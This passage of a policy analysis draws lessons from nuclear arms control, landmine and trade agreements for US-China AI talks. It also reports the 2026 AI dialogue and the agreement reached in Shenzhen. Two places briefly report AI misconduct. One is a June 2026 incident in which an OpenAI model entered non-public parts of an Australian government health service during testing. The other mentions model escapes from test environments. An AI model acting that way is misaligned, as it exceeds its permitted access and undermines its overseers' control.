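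A stronger rival explanation is that the two governments had other reasons to agree. An essay in The New York Review of Books mainly credits the shock of the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Both governments also wanted to reduce radioactive fallout and to make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. These interests existed before the speech, and the three governments had agreed on the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them.

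Kennedy's promise also required the United States to give up fairly little. The country had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, and the Soviet Union had finished its own that December. A government that intended to resume testing eventually could have made the same promise while it studied the results, so by Kydd's reasoning the promise was weak evidence that the United States could be trusted.

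Satellites help explain why limits on missiles became possible by 1972. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* recounts that in the early 1970s, when satellite photography had become much more powerful, the superpowers agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Gleason (2020) identifies the ABM Treaty as the first formal ban on such interference. The Americans could now count Soviet missile silos without visiting them, so they did not have to trust the Soviet government to report the number honestly.

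One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether the superpowers later accepted risks they had refused in 1963. On inspections, they mostly did not. The disagreement that had blocked a comprehensive test ban remained, and the 1972 agreements did not provide for on-site inspections. The superpowers first agreed to regular inspections of each other's missile sites in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, twenty-four years after the test ban.

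Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, argue that accepting inspections was an act of trust, because Gorbachev had to believe that the Americans would not exploit what they saw. This suggests that trust mattered in 1987, but it developed under a new Soviet leader, and the agreements of the 1960s contributed little to it directly.

The early agreements may have helped in ways that did not depend on trust. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the Hotline to keep the Soviets from misreading the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean, according to the official history accompanying the *Memorandum of Understanding*. The superpowers used the line again in the 1973 war, and modernised it three times. Their diplomats also gained experience in writing treaties together, which can make a rival easier to negotiate with even when a government is no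 more confident about that rival's intentions.

Bunn's best case for unilateral steps comes from September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy many of them. Gorbachev, and later the Russian government, responded with similar cuts. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever. They went much further than anything in 1963, and the governments made them without negotiating a treaty. But the United States also badly wanted Soviet weapons secured before the country broke up, and both governments had less use for short-range weapons as the Cold War ended.

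### Why a good record may prove little

Governments usually keep the agreements they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this is not a good reason to expect them to keep stricter ones, because governments choose which agreements to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsal time. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music.

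An agreement's depth can be measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply with a shallow agreement for years without giving up much. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles at a time when the United States was building none. It let the Soviet Union finish those under construction and let both countries add missiles on submarines. SALT II, its successor, required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

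Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, which is often cited as a model for cooperation. They draw on research suggesting that countries were already willing to make many of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol required. Most of the cuts made by the mid-1990s came before countries ratified it.

States have sometimes complied much less well with more demanding agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and several members broke the limits. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the maximum of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced.

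Kydd's calculation helps show why the depth of an agreement matters. This example again starts with trust of 0.4 and assumes that a trustworthy state never cheats. An untrustworthy state has little reason to break a hotline agreement, so its assumed chance of doing so is only 2 per cent a year. It has more reason to break a strict limit on AI training, so the assumed chance there is 20 per cent a year. The table shows how much trust other states should have after seeing no violation for ten years.

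| Agreement | Chance of a violation each year | Violations that others notice | Trust after ten clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 2% | All | 0.45 |
| Training limit | 20% | All | 0.86 |
| Training limit | 20% | Half | 0.66 |
| Training limit | 20% | None | 0.40 |

A state that complies with a hotline agreement for ten years gives other states little more reason to trust it. Complying with a limit on AI training for that long is much better evidence, but only if other states would have noticed a violation.

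Downs and colleagues also doubt that trust can replace enforcement as agreements deepen. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A 5 per cent cut lasts if each country expects cheating to bring two rounds of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of much more than 37 per cent, because cheating is too tempting. Similarly, when governments made larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also changed world trade rules so that an accused country could no longer veto a ruling against it.

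The objection has limits. The INF Treaty and the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons required deep cuts without any formal means of punishing violations. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as counterexamples, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have reduced its forces anyway. This caution is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to test. A government that has become more trustworthy will usually want different policies too, so an observer can attribute any agreement it makes to the new policies rather than to greater trust.

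### What would make an AI agreement informative

An AI agreement builds trust only if a government planning to race ahead in secret would find it harder to accept than a government that wants a mutual limit. Making the agreement expensive is not enough, because a government planning to cheat may be able to pay as easily as an honest one. If both governments had to put a billion dollars into an AI safety fund, for example, each would learn very little about the other's intentions.

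By this standard, the most popular first agreements are weak signals. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement on nuclear weapons required little of their governments, as would a joint effort to keep AI away from terrorists. The incident channel demands about as little as the Hotline. Lonergan notes that China sees AI risks partly as a threat to the security of its ruling party, so it has its own reason to act against misuse.

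An agreement that is easy to sign can become informative when a government uses it to its own disadvantage. If China used the incident channel to report a malfunction in one of its military systems before American intelligence discovered it, China would be exposing a weakness that a hostile government would prefer to hide. The United States would learn more from that report than it did from China's original signature.

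Inspections look like a better first test for the hardest limits. If the two countries each opened one large data centre to the other's inspectors for six months and let them check what its chips were doing, a government running a secret programme there would have to stop it, move it or risk exposure. An honest government would lose less. But a dishonest government that could choose the site could open a harmless one and learn about its rival's security in return. The test would be more demanding if each country picked the site from a list of those the other had declared.

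A verified pause would reveal even more about each government's intentions. If both governments kept a fifth of their AI chips idle for six months, they would lose development time they could never recover. A government determined to win the race would value that time more than one that wanted both countries to slow down. A rival would learn much less from the pause if the other government had a large hidden supply of chips, since it could continue development on those. Inspectors would first need a fairly good count of each country's chips, and MIRI's researchers expect small hidden clusters to be hard to find.

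The first agreement can also be too demanding. Honest governments worry that foreign inspectors will steal model designs or military secrets, so they may refuse a test that exposes too much. Their caution would then look like bad intentions. Governments could start with an older data centre, or one that does no military work, and move on to more sensitive sites if the first inspections went well. As in Watson's model, each step should be large enough to tempt a cheat but small enough that a betrayal would not be disastrous.

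Trust in a government may not outlast its leaders. In Kydd's model, a state's intentions stay the same, but an American president can abandon a predecessor's policy within days. China would therefore learn less about American behaviour in 2030 from a concession by the Trump administration than from one written into law by Congress.

Nuclear weapons belong to governments, but private companies develop much of the most advanced AI. If a company broke an agreed training limit without its government's knowledge, the other country might conclude that the government had cheated. The government's response would be better evidence of whether it had cheated than the violation itself, because a government that had secretly approved the work would have more to lose by shutting down the project and letting foreign inspectors confirm it.

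## Whether narrow first agreements relieve pressure for harder limits

People who worry that a narrow agreement makes a harder one less likely also cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty ended the American, Soviet and British tests that frightened the public most, but the superpowers went on testing underground for almost thirty years. On this view, the treaty relieved pressure for a ban on all testing, because many people who had wanted one no longer felt it was urgent.

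### How a partial limit can split a coalition

Suppose a full ban on nuclear tests needs the support of 60 people out of 100. Thirty-five want it because they fear radioactive fallout, 30 because they fear the arms race, and 35 oppose it. The ban has 65 supporters, enough to pass. If governments first ban only the tests that spread fallout, the 35 people who feared fallout have what they wanted. If they then lose interest, the full ban is left with 30 supporters.

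The coalition does not need to lose all 35 to fail. It has only five supporters to spare, so six departures are enough.

Even a full ban with 65 supporters may have to wait, perhaps because a rival state refuses inspections. The delay gives opponents time to back the partial ban. If 25 of them join the 35 people who fear fallout, the partial ban passes without support from anyone who fears the arms race. Opponents usually want concessions in return, and those concessions can make the next limit harder to win even if the public stays interested.

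A partial ban could also win supporters for the full one. If several years without violations reassured 15 opponents whose only objection was that the other country might cheat, the full ban would have 45 supporters. It would reach 60 only if 15 of the people who feared fallout also kept supporting it. A first agreement that satisfies a large group therefore has to win over many opponents to make up for the support the full ban loses.

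### Testing after 1963

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests. Of these, 1,177, or about two thirds, took place after 1963. The table compares the seven years up to the 1963 treaty with the seven years after it.

| Years | American tests | Soviet tests | Both countries, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1963 | 262 | 188 | 64 |
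| 1964–1970 | 314 | 110 | 61 |

The average number of tests a year barely changed, but that comparison depends on the years chosen. The earlier period includes a pause of almost three years and then a rush of 175 tests in 1962 alone. Later testing was about two thirds below the 1962 level but more than triple that of the early 1950s, when the two countries averaged fewer than 20 tests a year.

The treaty changed the Soviet programme more than the American one. The United States had resumed testing underground in September 1961, and more than half of its 1962 tests were underground. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, so it had to learn a new method, and its testing fell by about 40 per cent.

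The treaty's benefit to public health was large. According to the United Nations, an underground explosion releases negligible fallout if the ground fully contains it, although some tests vent radioactive debris to the surface. UN scientists estimate that the average person's yearly radiation dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963 and had fallen by about 95 per cent by 2000. Some of that fall came from natural decay, and France and China, which had not joined the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. But most atmospheric tests had been American or Soviet, and without the treaty either country could have resumed them at any time.

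### What the American military received

President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and many senators would not vote for it against the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. The chiefs supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
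- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better equipment for detecting violations by other countries

Kennedy confirmed the commitments in a letter to the Senate's leaders, and on 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The last safeguard would have helped to verify a full ban, but the first two made one less likely. They committed the government to the testing that a full ban would end, and funded laboratories and a test site whose staff had good reasons to want testing to continue. In the coalition example, concessions like these would be needed to win over 25 opponents. Because of them, the treaty could have slowed progress toward a full ban even if every protester had kept protesting.

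### The decline of the protest movement

Much of the public campaign against testing had been about fallout. Scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive material that falls on grass and gets into milk. At Easter 1962 about 200,000 people joined marches against nuclear weapons in 13 countries.

*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) traces the movement's decline in the United States between 1963 and 1980. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud*, 64 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters in 1959 that nuclear war was the country's most urgent problem, but only 16 per cent did in 1964.

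Those two polls can't show how much of the drop the treaty caused. They are five years apart, and the Cuban missile crisis came between them. Answers to a question about the most urgent problem also depend on how worried people are about other problems, and by 1964 many Americans were thinking about civil rights. Outside the United States, the marches were still growing after the treaty, and by 1964 half a million people were marching in 20 countries.

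Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the disarmament movement's steep decline from the mid-1960s. Some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Others, like much of the public, believed that the treaty and better relations with the Soviet Union had ended the danger. Many moved on to opposing the Vietnam War.

Boyer's explanation also includes the treaty and the war. He added that tests became easy to forget once they were underground, that people had high hopes for civilian nuclear power, and that deterrence theory made large arsenals seem reassuring. The treaty directly caused the loss of visible tests but had little to do with the war or the hopes for nuclear power.

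The public had good reason to stop worrying about fallout, but not about the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament*, Boyer considered whether people had relaxed because the danger had really fallen. He called this the most reassuring answer but did not accept it.

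### Would a full ban have come sooner?

By relieving public pressure, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did lasting damage only if a full ban on nuclear testing was achievable without it. The earlier negotiations suggest that a full ban would have been difficult. The movement against testing was near its height and Kennedy wanted a comprehensive treaty, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections. The partial treaty probably reduced the chance of a full ban in the following years, but that chance may already have been small.

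The next formal limit on testing came in 1974, when the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This weak limit did not enter into force until 1990, and talks on a full ban between 1977 and 1980 failed.

Protest revived in the meantime, which Peace Magazine attributes to accidents at nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War and worsening relations with the Soviet Union. By 1980 American peace groups were uniting around a "freeze", a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York. The relief after 1963 lasted more than a decade but was not permanent. The new campaign did not quickly win a test ban either, so a lack of public pressure can't have been the only obstacle.

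Events in Soviet Kazakhstan more strongly support the idea that visible harm matters. In February 1989 an underground test near Semipalatinsk leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests, and a mass movement against testing formed within days. The Soviet Union conducted its last test there that October, and Kazakhstan's leader closed the site in 1991. People who had lived beside it for forty years forced a decision on testing after an underground explosion released radioactive material into the air, as the atmospheric tests banned by the 1963 treaty had. They also had political freedoms under Gorbachev that earlier protesters had lacked.

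### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The end of the Cold War made a full ban much easier to negotiate. The Soviet Union stopped testing after 1990, and in 1992 the US Congress imposed a pause on American tests. Talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in Geneva in 1994, in a forum that works by consensus, so India was able to block the finished text in August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3.

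In 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. China has signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

Nuclear testing nearly stopped even though the limit was not legally binding. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and the Arms Control Association's table lists only North Korean tests between 1999 and 2018. Governments can evidently keep to such a limit, at least while their rivals do the same.

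The partial ban of 1963 came 33 years before the comprehensive treaty, and the superpowers carried out more than a thousand tests in between. The partial ban can't be blamed for all of them, because the dispute over inspections came first and the United States was already moving its tests underground. The safeguards and the disappearance of visible fallout are the causes of delay most clearly connected to the partial ban. Its supporters could reasonably answer that, without it, many of those tests would have been in the open air.

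### Trade deals and the voter who already has enough

Economists have studied a similar problem in trade, where a deal between two countries may help or hinder a wider agreement. *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy, 1997) showed how a two-country deal can destroy political support for free trade among many countries.

Levy's argument depends on the voter whose support decides the outcome. These numbers are that voter's gain from each deal compared with having no deal.

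| Two-country deal | Wider deal | What happens to the wider deal |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +2 | It would have passed, but the two-country deal blocks it |
| +1 | +2 | It passes with or without the two-country deal |
| +1 | −1 | It fails with or without the two-country deal |

A voter who gains 3 from the two-country deal and 2 from the wider deal would have accepted the wider deal if it had been the only one on offer. Once the two-country deal is in place, moving to the wider deal would lose the voter 1, so the voter refuses. Levy found this most likely when the two countries have similar resources, because they can then gain from a wider choice of goods without exposing many workers or investors to cheaper competition.

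Levy also concluded that a two-country deal can never increase support for the wider one. A voter who prefers the two-country deal to nothing, and the wider deal to the two-country deal, must also prefer the wider deal to nothing, and so would have supported it from the start.

Levy's logic is hard to fault if preferences stay the same. But a first agreement that builds trust can change them, because a voter who expected a rival to cheat may come to value the wider agreement more. His model does not account for that change. It shows that a narrow agreement can help a broader one only if it changes what people believe or stand to gain.

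### What happened to tariffs

Researchers have tested whether countries that give some trading partners special access become slower to cut tariffs for everyone else. Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, compared American tariffs product by product and found that, in the world trade round that ended in 1994, the United States cut its general tariffs less on goods it already imported under special deals than on other goods.

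Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, found the same for the European Union. The EU cut general tariffs almost twice as much on goods outside its special deals as on goods covered by them. They estimate that the deals kept tariffs on the covered goods, which averaged 4.7 per cent, about 1.4 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been.

Trade evidence from Latin America suggests the opposite. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, studied ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001. When a country with a general tariff of 15 per cent let one partner's goods in tariff-free, it tended to cut the general tariff by more than three percentage points afterwards. They found no clear effect in customs unions, where members set a common tariff against outsiders.

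The difference makes sense given what the deals were for. The United States and the EU often gave poorer countries special access in return for help on other matters, such as drugs, migration or labour standards. Cutting tariffs for everyone would have made that access less valuable and given their partners less reason to help. The Latin American countries had much higher tariffs, so giving one partner free access led importers to buy from that partner even when another country was cheaper. Cutting the general tariff reduced this waste. Estevadeordal and colleagues also point out that the American and European research measured cuts made in a world trade round, while theirs measured cuts that governments made on their own.

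A narrow agreement is more likely to block a wider one when its members benefit from keeping others out. This is a problem for proposals to reserve advanced AI chips for treaty members, because members would lose their advantage over outsiders if everyone joined. Members that compete with an applicant might find reasons to delay its admission.

### Experiments on public support

Survey experiments can test more directly whether a weaker measure reduces pressure for stricter limits, because researchers can randomly choose who hears about the weaker measure. Most of these experiments concern climate policy.

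Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities ran six experiments comparing a carbon tax with a "nudge", a small change that influences people's choices without forbidding anything. The nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants said which policies they would adopt and could choose both. The table shows how many supported the tax.

| Participants | Weaker measure on offer | Support for the tax without it | Support for the tax with it |
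|---|---|---|---|
| 201 members of the public | Green electricity | 70% | 55% |
| 401 members of the public | Green electricity | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 members of the public, told the tax would be painful | Green electricity | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 members of the public, told the tax would be painful | Pension savings | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green electricity, considered before the tax | 76% | 59% |

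Support for the tax fell when the weaker measure dealt with the same problem but stayed the same when it concerned pensions, so it is unlikely that people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. Support also fell among the graduates, even though they were trained in public policy and more than half had held a job that influenced it. However, the fall from 72 to 63 per cent could be due to chance, as could a similar fall in another group that heard about the tax's costs.

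The last of the six experiments, with 757 people, tested whether telling people how little the nudge would achieve could restore support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. It rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added that the nudge would do little about total emissions. About four fifths of participants still supported the nudge, so people could learn that it was weak and still support it.

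In the coalition example, most of the drops in the table would defeat a ban with 65 supporters out of 100, but a ban with 85 would survive all of them. Pressure relief therefore matters most for limits that have barely enough support.

Voluntary action by companies can have a similar effect. In experiments reported by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz in 2019, modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper on activism and corporate self-regulation, finds that letting companies regulate themselves saves administrative costs but causes delay. The activists' reaction is the more worrying result for AI campaigners, who might expect the most committed supporters of a limit to notice when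 a substitute is weak.

Other experiments tested whether thinking about one's own efforts reduces support for government action. In surveys of more than 14,000 people in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident, those asked to list their energy-saving actions became less willing to support a carbon tax, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy on farming.

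The effect does not always appear. *Moderating spillover* (2021) found that reflecting on personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. It reduced support only under certain conditions, including that the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. Most AI red lines would put their direct costs on companies and armed forces, so voters may have less reason to use a weak limit as an excuse not to support harder ones.

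All these experiments measured opinions soon after people read or wrote something. No participant lived under the weaker policy for years, and none of the policies was a treaty with a rival. The experiments show that a weak measure can reduce demand for a strong one, but they can't be used to predict how large the effect would be in an international negotiation.

### The landmine protocol that satisfied nobody

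Landmines are the best counterexample. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to seek a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them and can kill civilians for decades after a war. Governments first took up the problem in the CCW, where they could act only by consensus.

On 3 May 1996, CCW members adopted a revised protocol on mines. It extended the rules to civil wars and required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines left outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves. But states could still make and use anti-personnel mines, and could delay meeting some technical requirements for nine years after the protocol took effect.

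The campaign treated the result as a failure and kept asking for a ban. Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa that October, and 50 took part. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the participants by inviting them back to sign a ban before the end of 1997. Austria wrote a draft, and governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused.

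In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty, nineteen months after the weak protocol was adopted. The treaty entered into force in March 1999, only three months after the protocol did. In a reflection on antinuclear activism, Laura Reed attributes the treaty to a partnership between humanitarian organisations and states.

The protocol did not stop the landmine ban, and it may have helped by showing that the CCW would not produce one. Governments that wanted a ban could no longer say they were waiting for the official talks. But the campaign had been growing since 1992, and Belgium had passed a national ban in 1995, so a treaty might have followed even if the CCW talks had produced nothing.

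The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, a step the 1996 protocol did not require.

### When a weak text calms campaigners

The protocol did not split the landmine campaign because the campaigners all wanted the same thing, and a rule about self-destructing mines did little for a farmer's family if older mines were still in the field. The test ban movement's members had different fears, and the 1963 treaty almost completely resolved one of them. A coalition can estimate its risk of splitting by asking how many members would stop campaigning if a particular limit passed.

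The AI coalition looks more like the movement against testing. Participants in the Global Call's workshops have raised subjects ranging from children's safety to loss of control. An agreement on children's safety might satisfy many parents who would otherwise support a broader treaty. A rule on nuclear launch would probably relieve less pressure, because few people who fear superintelligence would think it addressed that fear.

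Pressure for harder limits also depends partly on whether people can still see the harm. Mines went on injuring civilians after May 1996, and journalists could photograph the victims. Underground nuclear tests were out of sight until one leaked. The closest AI equivalent to underground testing might be a rule that developers keep unreleased models in sealed test environments. This would be a real improvement if it prevented escapes like those that preceded the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, but companies could go on building more capable models while the public heard much less about them.

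The carbon tax experiment suggests that campaigners can reduce the risk by saying openly what a weak limit leaves out. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. The 1963 treaty tried this in its preamble, which said that the parties sought to end all nuclear tests for all time, but it set no date and no automatic consequence for failure. The landmine campaign had more success because it had announced its goal years earlier and publicly judged the protocol against it.

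Governments that wanted a landmine ban could also write one without the military powers, because each country that gave up its mines protected civilians on its own territory. Opponents of nuclear testing did not have this option, since a test ban without the superpowers would have stopped very few tests. A limit on superintelligence likewise needs both the United States and China.

A coalition that receives a weak offer can compare accepting it with holding out. Let *w* be the share of the hard limit's benefit that the weak limit would provide. Let *q* be the chance of getting the hard limit later if the coalition accepts, and *p* the chance if it refuses the weak limit and holds out. Accepting is better when

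*w* + *q* × (1 − *w*) > *p*

If a weak limit provides 40 per cent of the hard limit's benefit and leaves a 10 per cent chance of getting the hard limit, accepting it is worth 46 per cent of that benefit. The coalition should refuse only if holding out gives it a better than 46 per cent chance of the hard limit. If the weak limit provides only 5 per cent of the benefit, accepting it is worth 14.5 per cent, and a 15 per cent chance is enough to justify holding out.

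By this test, the 1963 treaty looks like a good agreement for people who feared fallout and a doubtful one for those who feared the arms race, because the two groups would have given *w* very different values. People are likely to disagree over AI in the same way. Someone mainly worried about an accident between nuclear powers could readily accept a hotline, while someone who expects superintelligence to be fatal would put the hotline's *w* close to zero. Even that person should accept the hotline if it leaves the chance of a harder limit unchanged, since refusing would gain nothing.

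## Whether separate AI talks are reaching hard limits in time

Governments have so far negotiated over AI in separate talks. Since late 2024, the United States and China have discussed nuclear weapons, AI incidents and military decisions, while members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. The UN has also opened a general forum on AI. The results give some idea of whether easy agreements lead to hard ones, but two years is a short time, and nobody has tried to negotiate a comprehensive treaty for comparison.

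### From nuclear weapons to an AI dialogue

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account that Lonergan quotes. That wording covers only the final decision. Either country could still let AI analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and so influence what the human decides.

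Almost two years passed before the next agreement. Trump took office in January 2025, and Quartz (2026) described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under his presidency. The subject had come up when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. However, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

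In September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each government could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions within the two countries' consultations on economics and trade. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical.

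| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about systems more capable than humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government continued to write "AI". The name matters little, but the difference is a reason for caution when only one government has described an agreement.

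### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly said what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they have also not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

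A recent case shows how hard the definition may be. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The United States might regard this as a matter for itself, OpenAI and Australia, but China might want to know about any American model that has broken into a government system, because the next system could be China's.

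Both countries have suggested how to fill the gaps. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited an unnamed person involved in the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The commentary proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a government that failed to report.

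A reporting duty with deadlines and consequences would be much more demanding than a telephone line. The two lists also show a disagreement about who should write the rules. Yuyuan Tantian wanted China to participate fully and more countries to have a say, while Bessent had spoken in May of spreading American standards to the world.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the only source for the details of this agreement.

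Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the first version, a drone could not choose its own target. The last version might allow that if a person had ordered the operation. Commanders already order major operations, so that version would require very little change.

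The Chinese account is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. Xi had also called for human control of AI two months earlier in Washington, so the Chinese text adds little to the September one.

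Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. Governments often leave sensitive points out of public summaries, and a promise to keep humans involved fits what China has said before. But a commander could not tell from either account which weapons are affected, and another government would struggle to accuse the United States or China of breaking the agreement.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, but as of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as scheduled for that month. The officials may have met without publicity or counted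 the leaders' own discussion as the meeting, which would fit the American deadline of "by November".

### Tariffs and chips at the same meetings

The same officials have handled AI and trade, so they could have exchanged concessions on one for concessions on the other. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and repeated a pledge to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, ABC News reported. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

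On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few. The two leaders left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

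There is no public sign that either government traded a tariff cut or a chip licence for an AI commitment. If Bessent's account is right, they reached an understanding on military AI three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. That supports the view that separate talks can protect an easy agreement from disputes elsewhere. It also suggests that the agreement required little of China, which accepted it without receiving anything obvious in return. A limit on training advanced models would probably require concessions, and the two governments have not begun to discuss such a limit in public.

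### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The negotiations over autonomous weapons are the longest-running attempt to reach a separate agreement on an AI red line. CCW members held their first informal meeting of experts on the subject in May 2014. In 2016 they created a formal expert group, which first met in November 2017, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

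The principles did not ban anything. At the CCW's review conference in 2021, supporters of a treaty failed to start negotiations. Two years later, the members asked the expert group to work out the elements of a possible instrument and left open whether it would be binding.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York in May 2025. States outside the CCW could take part, but the consultations could not produce binding rules.

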